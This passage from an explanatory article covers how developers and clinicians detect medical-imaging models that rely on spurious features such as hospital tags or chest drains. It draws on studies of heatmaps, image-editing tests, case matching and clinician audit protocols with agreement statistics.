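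A heatmap that looks right doesn't rule out reliance on an irrelevant feature, since the model may still rely on a drain in other patients. To find out, developers have to change the feature, or compare cases that differ in it, and see whether the prediction changes.

### Models with planted artifacts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built models with known shortcuts and checked whether explanations revealed them. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each training set, they added an artifact (a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the images of only one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was pre-puberty, so a model could learn to recognise that stage by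 the tag. For comparison, they also trained normal models that did not rely on any of the three artifacts.

They scored heatmaps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They used three measures:

- The known-signal measure compares the reliant model's heatmap for a tagged image with the correct heatmap, which marks only the tag. A high score is good.
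- The unknown-signal measure compares the heatmaps of the reliant and normal models for an image without the tag. A high score is bad, because a reviewer who sees only such images gets no hint of the fault.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on the tag as well. A variant compares the normal model's heatmap directly with one that marks only the tag.

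The ranges below cover four heatmap methods on the bone-age X-rays.

| Measure | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm, against the reliant model | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| False alarm, against a heatmap of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | Not reported |

Someone who already suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image will therefore usually see it highlighted. But the heatmaps also highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation, a variant of input gradients that keeps only positive signals, had the best known-signal score (0.81) but also the worst false-alarm scores. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that heatmaps from this family of methods hardly depend on the network's later layers. Such a heatmap partly shows what is conspicuous in the image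 rather than what the model uses.

All four methods performed poorly on blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, with no explanation for the difference.

The unknown-signal scores are harder to interpret. For the tag, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' heatmaps differed on untagged images. This difference is little help in practice, because a developer usually has no normal version of the model to compare against.

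The study also tested concept scores and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers supplied examples of the artifacts, concept scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores could not distinguish a model that relied on an artifact from a normal one. However, concept scores produced fewer false alarms than heatmaps. Ranking training images helped only if the person chose a test image that contained the artifact.

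### The 200-person study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told one randomly chosen group about possible artifacts but not the other. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one type of explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Reliant model, uninformed | Reliant model, informed |
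|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to conclusively reject the faulty model, though their median rating fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model. People who saw influential training images gave the normal model a 3 as well, so their caution had little to do with the fault.

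About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field. The researchers did not recruit them for clinical expertise, and dog photographs are a poor substitute for X-rays. A radiologist might notice a misplaced highlight sooner, or might ignore a tag because so many X-rays have one.

### Later tests of the finding

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied to this work in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that its similarity scores were hard to interpret. In a toy example, the known-signal measure gave 1.00 to ideal heatmaps and 0.965 to pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the weakness may depend on how the heatmaps are scaled.

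Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reviewer with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on simple pictures of geometric shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which of the remaining networks relied on the artifact. With heatmaps, it was correct 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes and at least 98% of the time on three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on images from unaffected classes with no artifact, in which a person could see nothing wrong.

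This shows that explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people miss. But developers could not use the classifier to find an unknown shortcut, because it had to be trained on dozens of networks with the same planted artifact. This work also did not include tests on medical images, where the differences between networks may be less regular.

Results on chest X-rays were more encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added three types of artificial confounder to a diagnosis task and compared five explanation methods with Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. Attri-Net and one of the explanation methods, SHAP, performed best, and Sun and colleagues concluded that both could reliably identify the faulty behaviour. SHAP scores each part of an image by how much it changes the prediction, averaged over many combinations of the other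 parts. The pessimistic conclusions of the 2022 study therefore do not apply equally to all explanation methods. But the researchers again knew which confounders they had added, so the result mainly supports using explanations to check a feature that is already suspected.

More recent work has tested whether heatmaps of ordinary models fall on the disease. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines of 520 findings. The heatmap's highest point lay inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point of each finding hit the outline 88.8% of the time.

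A misplaced heatmap is weak evidence about any one prediction, and its meaning can change with the type of network. If it were a good sign of a wrong reason, heatmaps should be better placed on the findings a model detects. In the same hospital's images, this held for the convolutional network, whose rate rose from 54.1% for all annotated findings to 68.7% for those it flagged, but not for the transformer, whose rate fell from 36.8% to 15.1%. Across three sites, heatmaps improved the detection of classifier errors by at most 0.011 AUROC.

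Heatmaps seem to be even less reliable for vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), no method for explaining these models placed more than 22% of a heatmap's weight inside radiologists' outlines. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers clearly beat shuffled controls on the same test, so the images and scoring don't explain the poor results. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* also found that heatmaps for such models often don't reflect the visual evidence behind the models' answers.

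### Heatmaps that follow average anatomy

An audit by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, accepted for the 2026 medical-imaging conference MICCAI, showed that a well-placed heatmap can also be misleading. The researchers compared heatmaps from four vision-language models with regions that radiologists had marked in three public X-ray collections and in an additional group of patients with collapsed lungs. They also built simple anatomical templates that mark where a disease appears on average, regardless of the individual patient.

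The Russian-language article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps") reports that the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than these templates on typical cases. An enlarged heart, for example, is always in much the same place, so a heatmap centred there could come from a model that had learned only where hearts are. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, did locate the disease from the image itself, but only in atypical cases, where it differed clearly from the average picture.

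*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in language models asked to state where a disease was. GPT-4 did well on diseases with a fixed location and poorly on those that can appear anywhere. A team that reviews heatmaps should therefore include patients whose disease is in an unusual place, where a model that simply highlights the usual location is much less likely to produce a correct heatmap.

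The Hyderabad team also found that withholding diagnostic information from the models made their heatmaps less accurate. The New Indian Express quotes the principal investigator, Syed Faizan, as suggesting that the models may diagnose first and place the heatmap afterwards. In that case, the heatmap would illustrate the diagnosis rather than the evidence for it. The study's two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. A broader heatmap may seem more sensible to a doctor who wants to see surrounding tissue, which is another reason not to treat clinical plausibility as a test of faithfulness.

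### Adding the feature

The most direct test is to add the suspected feature to images that lack it and run the model again. If predictions shift towards the disease and nothing else in the image has changed, the feature caused the shift. For the chest drain, developers would take X-rays of healthy lungs, draw in a realistic drain and see how many the model now labels as collapsed.

Adebayo and colleagues summarise the result in a reliance score (their "spurious score"). It starts from images that do not contain the feature and that the model assigns to some other class:

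reliance score = images that move into the class when the feature is added ÷ all the images tested.

The reliance score excludes images the model already assigns to the class, because they cannot switch into it. Suppose a bone-age model assigns 400 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. After developers add the hospital tag to all 400, the model assigns 352 of them to pre-puberty. The reliance score is 352 ÷ 400 = 0.88.

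In the study, a model counted as reliant if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and as normal only if it scored below 0.10 for all three artifacts and every class. The example model therefore counts as reliant, but only narrowly, because with 400 images the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 0.91.

These limits separated clear cases for an experiment and are not safety standards. A model that scored 0.40 would fall between them, but a mark that turned four in ten negative X-rays positive would be a serious fault in a hospital. The score also counts only predictions that change class. If a drain raises the estimated probability of a collapsed lung from 5% to 45% and the cut-off is 50%, the score does not change, but the patient moves far up a worklist sorted by risk. Developers should also report the average change in probability.

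A control edit makes the score much easier to interpret. In the bone-age example, developers could place a blank grey rectangle of the same size where the tag would go. If the model's prediction still changed to pre-puberty for 340 of the 400 images, the model would be reacting to almost any disturbance in that corner, and the hospital's name would have little effect.

### Removing the feature

The reverse test is to remove the feature from images that contain it. If a model stops detecting a collapsed lung when the drain is removed from the image, although the collapse is still visible, the model was relying on the drain. Developers can cover the feature with a plain patch or fill the area with texture that matches its surroundings.

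Removing a suspected feature can fail to show that the model relies on it, because the model may use another feature that carries the same information. Inserting the feature doesn't have this weakness. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, for example, the network would still have been able to identify the hospital with the metal side markers painted over. If a prediction stays the same after one mark is removed, the test shows only that the mark wasn't necessary for the prediction in that image.

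Researchers can also use removal to check whether a model needs the image. In separate tests, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) hid the region relevant to a question, hid an irrelevant region, and replaced the whole scan with a different one. If a model uses the X-ray, hiding the relevant region should affect it, while hiding the irrelevant region should have little effect. The irrelevant region is needed as a control because covering any part of the image might disturb the model.

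The same audit included models that receive no image. A text-only version of MedGemma answered 83.8% of a set of 80 questions correctly, while a human reader who had the X-rays answered 81.3%. Evidently, a model can guess many answers from the wording of the question, such as the name of the disease it asks about. For these models, the irrelevant feature may be in the text, so editing the image will not expose it.

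### How edits can mislead

Both tests assume that the edit changes only the suspected feature, which is often untrue. A patch over a drain may hide the edge of the collapsed lung that runs beside it. The prediction would then fall because the disease is no longer visible, and developers would wrongly conclude that the model had used the drain. Inserting a tag can cause the same error if the tag covers part of a bone that the model needs.

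An edit may also make the image unlike anything in the training data. A black rectangle in the middle of a lung or a pasted drain with overly sharp edges can produce an arbitrary prediction. Software can fill the gap with realistic texture instead of a black rectangle, but it may draw healthy lung over disease or leave traces too faint for a person to see but detectable by a network.

A radiologist can look at a sample of edited images, without knowing which edit was intended, and confirm that the disease is unchanged. Developers can repeat the edit in a slightly different position or style, because an effect that appears with only one style of edit probably comes from the editing. They can also make an equally large edit to an unimportant area for comparison.

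### Editing chest X-rays with RoentMod

*RoentMod* describes a generative model of the same name that makes such edits more realistic. The user supplies a real chest X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass", and the software adds the finding. It is designed to preserve the rest of the patient's anatomy. The software combines an existing chest X-ray generator with an image-editing method and requires no further training.

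A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited X-rays without seeing the text instructions. They found 93% of the 800 images realistic. For six conditions, they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of cases. The figure was only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped both from the later tests. The two doctors saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the realism figure too high.

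The researchers also used the software to look for a less obvious shortcut, in which a model treats one disease as evidence for another. They took X-rays with no reported findings, made six edited versions of each with one added condition, and ran four existing models on all the images. In every model, adding one condition changed the predictions for the others. Adding a lung mass raised one model's scores for the other conditions by 20 to 58 percentiles. That model was Ark+. Another model, ElixrB, showed larger changes, of 58 to 75 percentiles, in its predictions for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs. Both models seem to have learned partly to detect that a patient is ill and to raise every score accordingly.

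The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the edits often added more than the researchers had asked for. For most other conditions, 35% to 50% of the edits also produced an enlarged heart, so a model that reported one in those images was right. Fluid in the lungs came with an enlarged heart in 92% of cases, which makes medical sense because heart failure commonly causes both. Ark+ and ElixrB also tended to report fluid whatever the researchers had added. This could equally be a shortcut or a reaction to some trace of the editing. An edit that altered the image without adding any disease would help tell these explanations apart.

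The researchers then trained a new model on real X-rays together with their edited versions. Each small batch of training images showed the same patient with and without an added finding, so the network had to learn to distinguish that finding from everything else about the patient. The new model's AUROC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a model trained only on the real X-rays when both were tested on held-out images from the hospital that supplied the training data and from the collection used to train the image generator. On two outside collections, it was 1% to 11% higher for five of the six conditions. Models trained on much larger collections still performed better on outside data.

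When the researchers repeated the editing test, most of the cross-reactions had disappeared. This result is less convincing than the gains on outside X-rays, because the model had been trained on images from the same editing software. The model also now tended to underestimate other diseases once it had detected one, which is a milder fault in the opposite direction. This happened because each edited X-ray had only one added condition, whereas real patients often have several.

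### Comparing patients with and without the feature

When a suspected feature is difficult to edit realistically, developers can instead compare real patients who have the same disease status but differ in that feature. For example, developers can't easily change an X-ray from one scanner into exactly what another scanner would have produced, or alter only the signs of a patient's sex.

For the chest drain, this divides the test images into four groups:

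| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | The model should detect the collapse | The model should detect it about as often |
| No collapse | The model should raise few alarms | The model should raise few alarms |

A model that relies on the chest drain will miss more collapsed lungs in images without a drain and raise more false alarms in images with a drain but no collapse. Overall accuracy can hide both faults because most test images show either both a collapse and a drain or neither.

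Such a comparison uses unaltered images, but the groups may differ in other ways. Doctors often let a small collapse heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see. A model could therefore miss more undrained cases without relying on drains. A radiologist can grade the size of each collapse so that developers can compare cases of similar size. The false alarms also need checking, since a lung that still has a drain may contain a little trapped air that the original label didn't record.

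The Warwick researchers instead tested their tumour-slide models within subgroups where the suspected feature hardly varied. This design is better when the feature affects most of the dataset, because it directly measures how much accuracy remains without the shortcut.

### Matching cases on the feature

Matching applies that idea to every case in the test set. Developers pair each patient who has the disease with one who does not but has the same value of the suspected feature, so the feature can't help the model tell the two apart. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 to rely on the type of scanner. To match on the scanner, developers would compare every fracture with an unbroken hip imaged on the same type of scanner.

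Recognising the scanner alone can raise a model's AUROC well above chance. Suppose scanner A produced 80 of 100 fracture images and 20 of 100 normal ones, and scanner B produced the rest. A model that gave every image from A one score and every image from B a lower one would rank 64% of fracture-normal pairs correctly and tie on another 32%. Ties count as half, so its AUROC would be 0.80. If developers keep 20 fracture and 20 normal images from each scanner, the same model's AUROC falls to 0.50, which is chance.

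Matching in this example discards 120 of the 200 images, and the loss grows quickly with each added feature. Few hospitals have enough cases to match on scanner, department, age and sex together, and small groups give unstable results. When exact matching would discard too many images, developers can match on the features most strongly linked to the disease and check the rest by inserting or removing them.

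AUROC can drop after matching simply because the remaining cases are harder. For example, if most unbroken hips from scanner B belonged to healthy young outpatients, removing them leaves older patients whose X-rays are difficult for anyone to read. A radiologist can check for this by reading both the full and the matched set. If the radiologist's accuracy stays about the same while the model's falls sharply, the cause is probably the scanner or something closely tied to it, not the harder cases.

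## Collecting clinicians' feedback on explanations

Experiments can establish that a model relies on a feature, but a clinician has to decide whether the feature is valid evidence. Clinicians can do this in two roles. A treating clinician sees one patient at a time and uses the model's output to help make a diagnosis, while an auditing clinician reviews many cases, with no patient waiting, to judge the model itself. Studies of clinicians who receive AI advice suggest that treating clinicians would miss many shortcuts if they audited the model as they worked, by reporting any explanation that looked wrong.

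### Why treating clinicians miss shortcuts

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

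Participants' baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six other cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants (226) also saw a heatmap with each prediction.

One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these faults obvious and expected participants to notice them and disregard the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

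| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When clinicians used the biased model, heatmaps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have slightly lowered accuracy, or they may have recovered more than half of the accuracy lost by using the biased model. Even with a 7.2-point improvement, clinicians would have been less accurate than with no AI. Most of the loss from the biased model was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

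A treating clinician would struggle to find this kind of fault. Someone who sees a high pneumonia score for one 82-year-old cannot tell that the model gives high scores to most people that age, and the patient may really have pneumonia. Each participant saw only three biased cases, and the study was an online survey of fairly young clinicians (median age 34) who were not imaging specialists. Radiologists might have made better use of the heatmaps.

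Expertise only partly protects clinicians from deferring to wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did so 45.5% of the time, down from 82.3%. The radiologists were given a suggested rating but no explanation to assess, so the experiment measures deference to advice rather than the ability to spot a shortcut.

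The effect was much smaller in pathology. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one after seeing the AI's at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

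### Written reasons and heatmaps

The type of explanation affects how easily it misleads. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: a suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written reason, or with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct.

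The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all cases. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a written reason were less accurate than those who saw a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or both explanations (by 7.3). A written reason can describe real details of an X-ray even when the suggested diagnosis is wrong. This combination was the most dangerous, as participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when its written reason was largely correct than when they saw no explanation.

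Participants nevertheless liked written reasons best and heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with written reasons, although all four conditions used the same classifier. Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one for finding faults. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, participants who saw both a written reason and a heatmap were 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only the written reason.

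The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant.

### Clinicians as auditors

With auditors, developers can group similar cases, ask directly whether a feature is valid evidence, and combine several people's answers. None of the studies above compared the two roles directly, so the case for auditing rests mainly on these differences in the task. The dermatologists' review of counterfactual images described earlier provides some support, since it found several undesirable features.

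In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced gastroenterologists about explanations for a network that sorts endoscopy images into normal and abnormal. The gastroenterologists saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, heatmaps for single concepts, concept scores, and prototypes that summarise the network's typical strategies. Three were positive about Grad-CAM, mostly because it was simple, and three were negative about the concept heatmaps, which contain more information.

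One of the five gastroenterologists wanted no explanations during procedures but thought the prototypes were useful for developing the model. Another noticed that polyps stained with blue dye formed a separate group, and explained that software often counts one polyp as several when the polyp's appearance changes during a procedure. A developer looking at the same plot might not have recognized this problem. The gastroenterologists largely agreed on what the prototypes represented, though the example images were too small to study in detail. Five questionnaires can't show how reliably doctors would find a shortcut, but they suggest that an explanation unsuited to use during procedures can still be useful in an audit.

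### Forms of feedback

An auditor can respond to an explanation in several ways, which differ in how long they take and how much developers learn from them. Kayser and colleagues measured an average of 36 seconds per judgment for an X-ray with a suggested finding and no explanation, and about 43 seconds with both explanations. The other times in the table are rough estimates.

| Feedback | Clinician's time | What it tells developers | What it leaves open |
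|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected label | Under a minute per image | The diagnosis is wrong | Which evidence misled the model |
| Region marked irrelevant | One to several minutes per image | Where the model should not look for evidence | Which property of the region is at fault |
| Concept accepted or rejected | A few minutes per concept | Whether a pattern should count in any image | Where the concept begins and ends |
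| Chosen exemplar | Under a minute per candidate | Which explanation is better | What makes it better |
| Plain-language request | Under a minute | What to ignore, and possibly why | Which images and pixels the words cover |

Correcting a label takes little effort, but it doesn't help when the model makes the right prediction for the wrong reason. The other forms of feedback address the reason for the prediction, and each needs some care.

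Drawing regions on images is the slowest form of feedback because the clinician must repeat it for every image. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee cite a project by Pfeuffer and colleagues that collected annotations on 3,000 chest X-rays. If each X-ray took two minutes, the work would take 100 hours. Developers can reduce this work by generating outlines from a concept vector and asking clinicians only to check them.

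A clinician can mark either what the model should ignore or what it should use, and the two have different effects. For example, a chest drain lies partly over the lung, so marking the lung as the area to use still lets the model use much of the drain. Marking the drain as an area to ignore may hide the edge of the collapsed lung beneath it. Neither method works well for a change in brightness that covers the whole image.

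*DWARF* (Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues, 2024) used the second kind of mark, outlines of the area that shows each disease. Its model takes an X-ray and the name of a disease and produces an attention map, a heatmap showing which parts of the image the model weighted for that disease. An added component for each disease converts the map into an outline, and training rewards both a correct diagnosis and an outline close to the expert's. The model learns one disease at a time, in a repeating cycle.

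On an X-ray collection with 13 types of finding, this achieved an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.809 for an earlier method that also trained on outlines. The maps' overlap with the experts' outlines rose from 0.139 to 0.182 but remained low on the Dice scale, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match.

The outlines came with public datasets, and no clinician reviewed or corrected the model's explanations, although Luo and colleagues describe this as learning from expert feedback. Two clinicians later compared maps for 20 X-rays. One preferred DWARF's in 15 cases and the other in 18, but the alternative was a model without this extra training. Their preference is also weak evidence of faithfulness. When the added components started from random values, they tended to highlight the same area in every image, so a component can learn to draw a plausible outline without finding the disease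 in that patient.

**Concepts.** Rejecting a concept can be far more efficient, since one decision covers every image in which the concept appears. But a network's concepts may not match a doctor's. In the endoscopy study, heatmaps for single concepts suggested that the model used instruments as evidence of a normal bowel. Storås and colleagues tested this by pasting insertion tubes into images without instruments. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, as expected if the tube pushes predictions towards "normal".

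The network associated instruments marked with the number 20 with abnormal images, and for bright white instruments the most important concepts did not represent an instrument. A clinician's rejection of "instruments" would therefore match no single pattern in the network. The concept scores had rated instruments as insignificant, so a clinician who saw only those scores would have had no reason to reject instruments. Three of the five gastroenterologists were positive about the scores.

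A clinician can also point to a good explanation and a bad one instead of drawing on images. In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) tried to replace thousands of annotations with one example of each. Their network, trained on 3,200 images, sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, viral pneumonia, lung opacity and normal. The images came from a collection in which many contain text, marks or timestamps. Retraining made the network's heatmaps more like the good example and less like the bad one.

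The heatmaps improved slightly, covering on average 70.5% of the region that radiologists had marked as relevant, up from 68.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0%, and from 92.5% to 85.5% for COVID-19. Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have been using irrelevant marks and lost that advantage, or that the two examples may have been poorly chosen. The test images came from the same collection, so the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right. Inserting and removing the marks would have been a better test.

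Their measure of a good heatmap also counts only how much of the relevant region the heatmap covers, so one that highlighted the entire image, timestamps included, would score perfectly. Software used this measure and existing annotations to choose the two examples, so the experiment didn't test whether clinicians could choose better ones.

A clinician would have to look through a pool of candidate heatmaps to find the examples. At about 40 seconds each, 100 heatmaps would take more than an hour, which is still much less time than drawing on thousands of images. The two examples would be less ambiguous if they came from the same X-ray, with one highlighting the drain and the other the edge of the lung, because X-rays from different patients differ in too many ways for the contrast to be clear.

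Clinicians can give feedback in plain language, such as "ignore the tube". Developers must then work out whether "the tube" means the chest drain, the breathing tube or both, find the affected images, and convert the request into regions or concepts. The clinician should check the result on a sample. Plain language is also the only form of feedback in which clinicians can easily give a reason. For example, "We insert the drain after the diagnosis" explains why the feature is invalid and alerts developers to other traces of treatment that nobody has marked yet.

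For an artifact with a clear shape, it makes sense to ask clinicians for a short written reason and the concept they reject, and to use a few dozen hand-drawn regions to check that software has found the artifact. Mass annotation is worth the effort only when no usable concept describes the feature.

### A review protocol

The studies of over-reliance are a warning for audits too, because an auditor who sees the model's answer first may simply find reasons to agree with it. The following procedure limits that risk:

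1. Select cases from the suspicious groups and add a random sample of ordinary ones. Include right and wrong predictions.
2. Let each clinician read the case without the model's output and record a diagnosis, a level of confidence and the evidence for it.
3. Show the prediction and the explanation. Ask separately whether the diagnosis is right and whether the highlighted feature is valid evidence for it.
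4. Offer at least four answers about the feature: "valid", "irrelevant", "unfamiliar" and "cannot tell what is highlighted".
5. Have two or more clinicians judge every item without seeing one another's answers.
6. Mix in explanations already known to be sound or faulty.
7. Record every disagreement, discuss it, and keep the original answers along with the final decision and the reason for it.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) built an interface that follows the order in steps 2 and 3. Users select the signs they see in a knee X-ray, then give a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's prediction and heatmap. This separates their own judgment from any change they make after seeing the AI's advice. The users were 51 high-school students, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would perform.

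Developers can measure that change with the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues describe. If *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the final one, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*).

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a collapsed lung at 20%, the model puts it at 80%, and the radiologist then moves to 50%. The weight of advice is the radiologist's shift divided by the initial gap, or 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the two initial estimates are equal. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across earlier research and 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk. If a reviewer in an audit has a high value on predictions known to be wrong, that is a reason to doubt their verdicts on the explanations. Reviewers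 also need enough time, since time pressure increased the experts' reliance on the AI.

The planted explanations in step 6 test whether a reviewer can recognise a fault. If someone rejects 12 of 20 faulty explanations but also 10 of 20 sound ones, their rejections barely distinguish between the two. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar test, in which the researchers shuffled the explanations of recommended insulin doses in 10 cases so that contributions were assigned to the wrong features. Experts checked that none of the results resembled a plausible but rare case, and the researchers did not tell the physician that the explanations were faulty.

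Shuffling produces an explanation that misrepresents the model. An audit for shortcuts also needs explanations that accurately describe a faulty model, such as heatmaps from a network trained to recognise a hospital tag. Examples without faults should come from models that have passed the insertion and removal tests, on cases with a reliable diagnosis. It seems fair to tell reviewers that some items are faulty without saying which, because in the dog-breed study the only group that rejected the faulty model had been warned about artifacts.

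Public labels are not always reliable enough to serve as correct answers. When Baltay and colleagues scored students against a public collection's labels, AI advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. They also asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same 50 knees without seeing the labels. The panel classed 23 as indeterminate, and on the other 27 the improvement was smaller and not significant (78.4% to 80.8%). An auditor may therefore disagree with a label because the label is wrong or because the image does not permit a definite answer.

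### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who call nearly everything "valid" will agree most of the time even if neither can recognise a shortcut. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two radiologists each judge the same 100 highlighted features:

| | B: valid | B: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: valid | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| A: irrelevant | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

They agree on 80 features, so the observed agreement is 0.80. To find the agreement expected by chance, multiply the two radiologists' rates for each answer and add the products:

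(0.78 × 0.82) + (0.22 × 0.18) = 0.68.

Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

(0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.38, using unrounded figures.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0.38 is much less impressive than 80% agreement. Of the 30 features that at least one radiologist called irrelevant, the radiologists agreed on only 10. Developers who retrained a model using every rejection would be relying on 20 disputed judgments.

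Even careful reviewers can have low agreement. In the knee study, the three readers had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.38 on whether the disease was present and 0.18 on its exact grade. If reviewers disagree about the disease, they are likely to disagree about the evidence for it. The question may also be unclear. For example, one radiologist may take "irrelevant" to mean "not a sign of disease" and another may take it to mean "not useful in an emergency". Discussing a first batch of about 20 cases can reveal this before the full review begins.

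The calculation can include "unfamiliar" as a third row and column, with a third product added to the chance figure. Reviewers should not have to change it to one of the other answers. The knee panel met to settle disagreements without a fixed rule, so images with identical initial ratings could end up with different grades. Writing down the reason for each decision makes such inconsistencies easier to find.

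### When clinicians reject a valid signal

A serious objection to this process is that clinicians may reject a real sign of disease that is unknown to medicine. A network that can recognise a patient's sex from a knee X-ray might also detect a sign of disease that doctors have never noticed. If developers always trained the model to match the experts, it could never learn anything the experts didn't know. One of the gastroenterologists raised the related concern that doctors may lose trust in a correct prediction when they see the model focus on an unexpected detail, since a model need not interpret images as doctors do.

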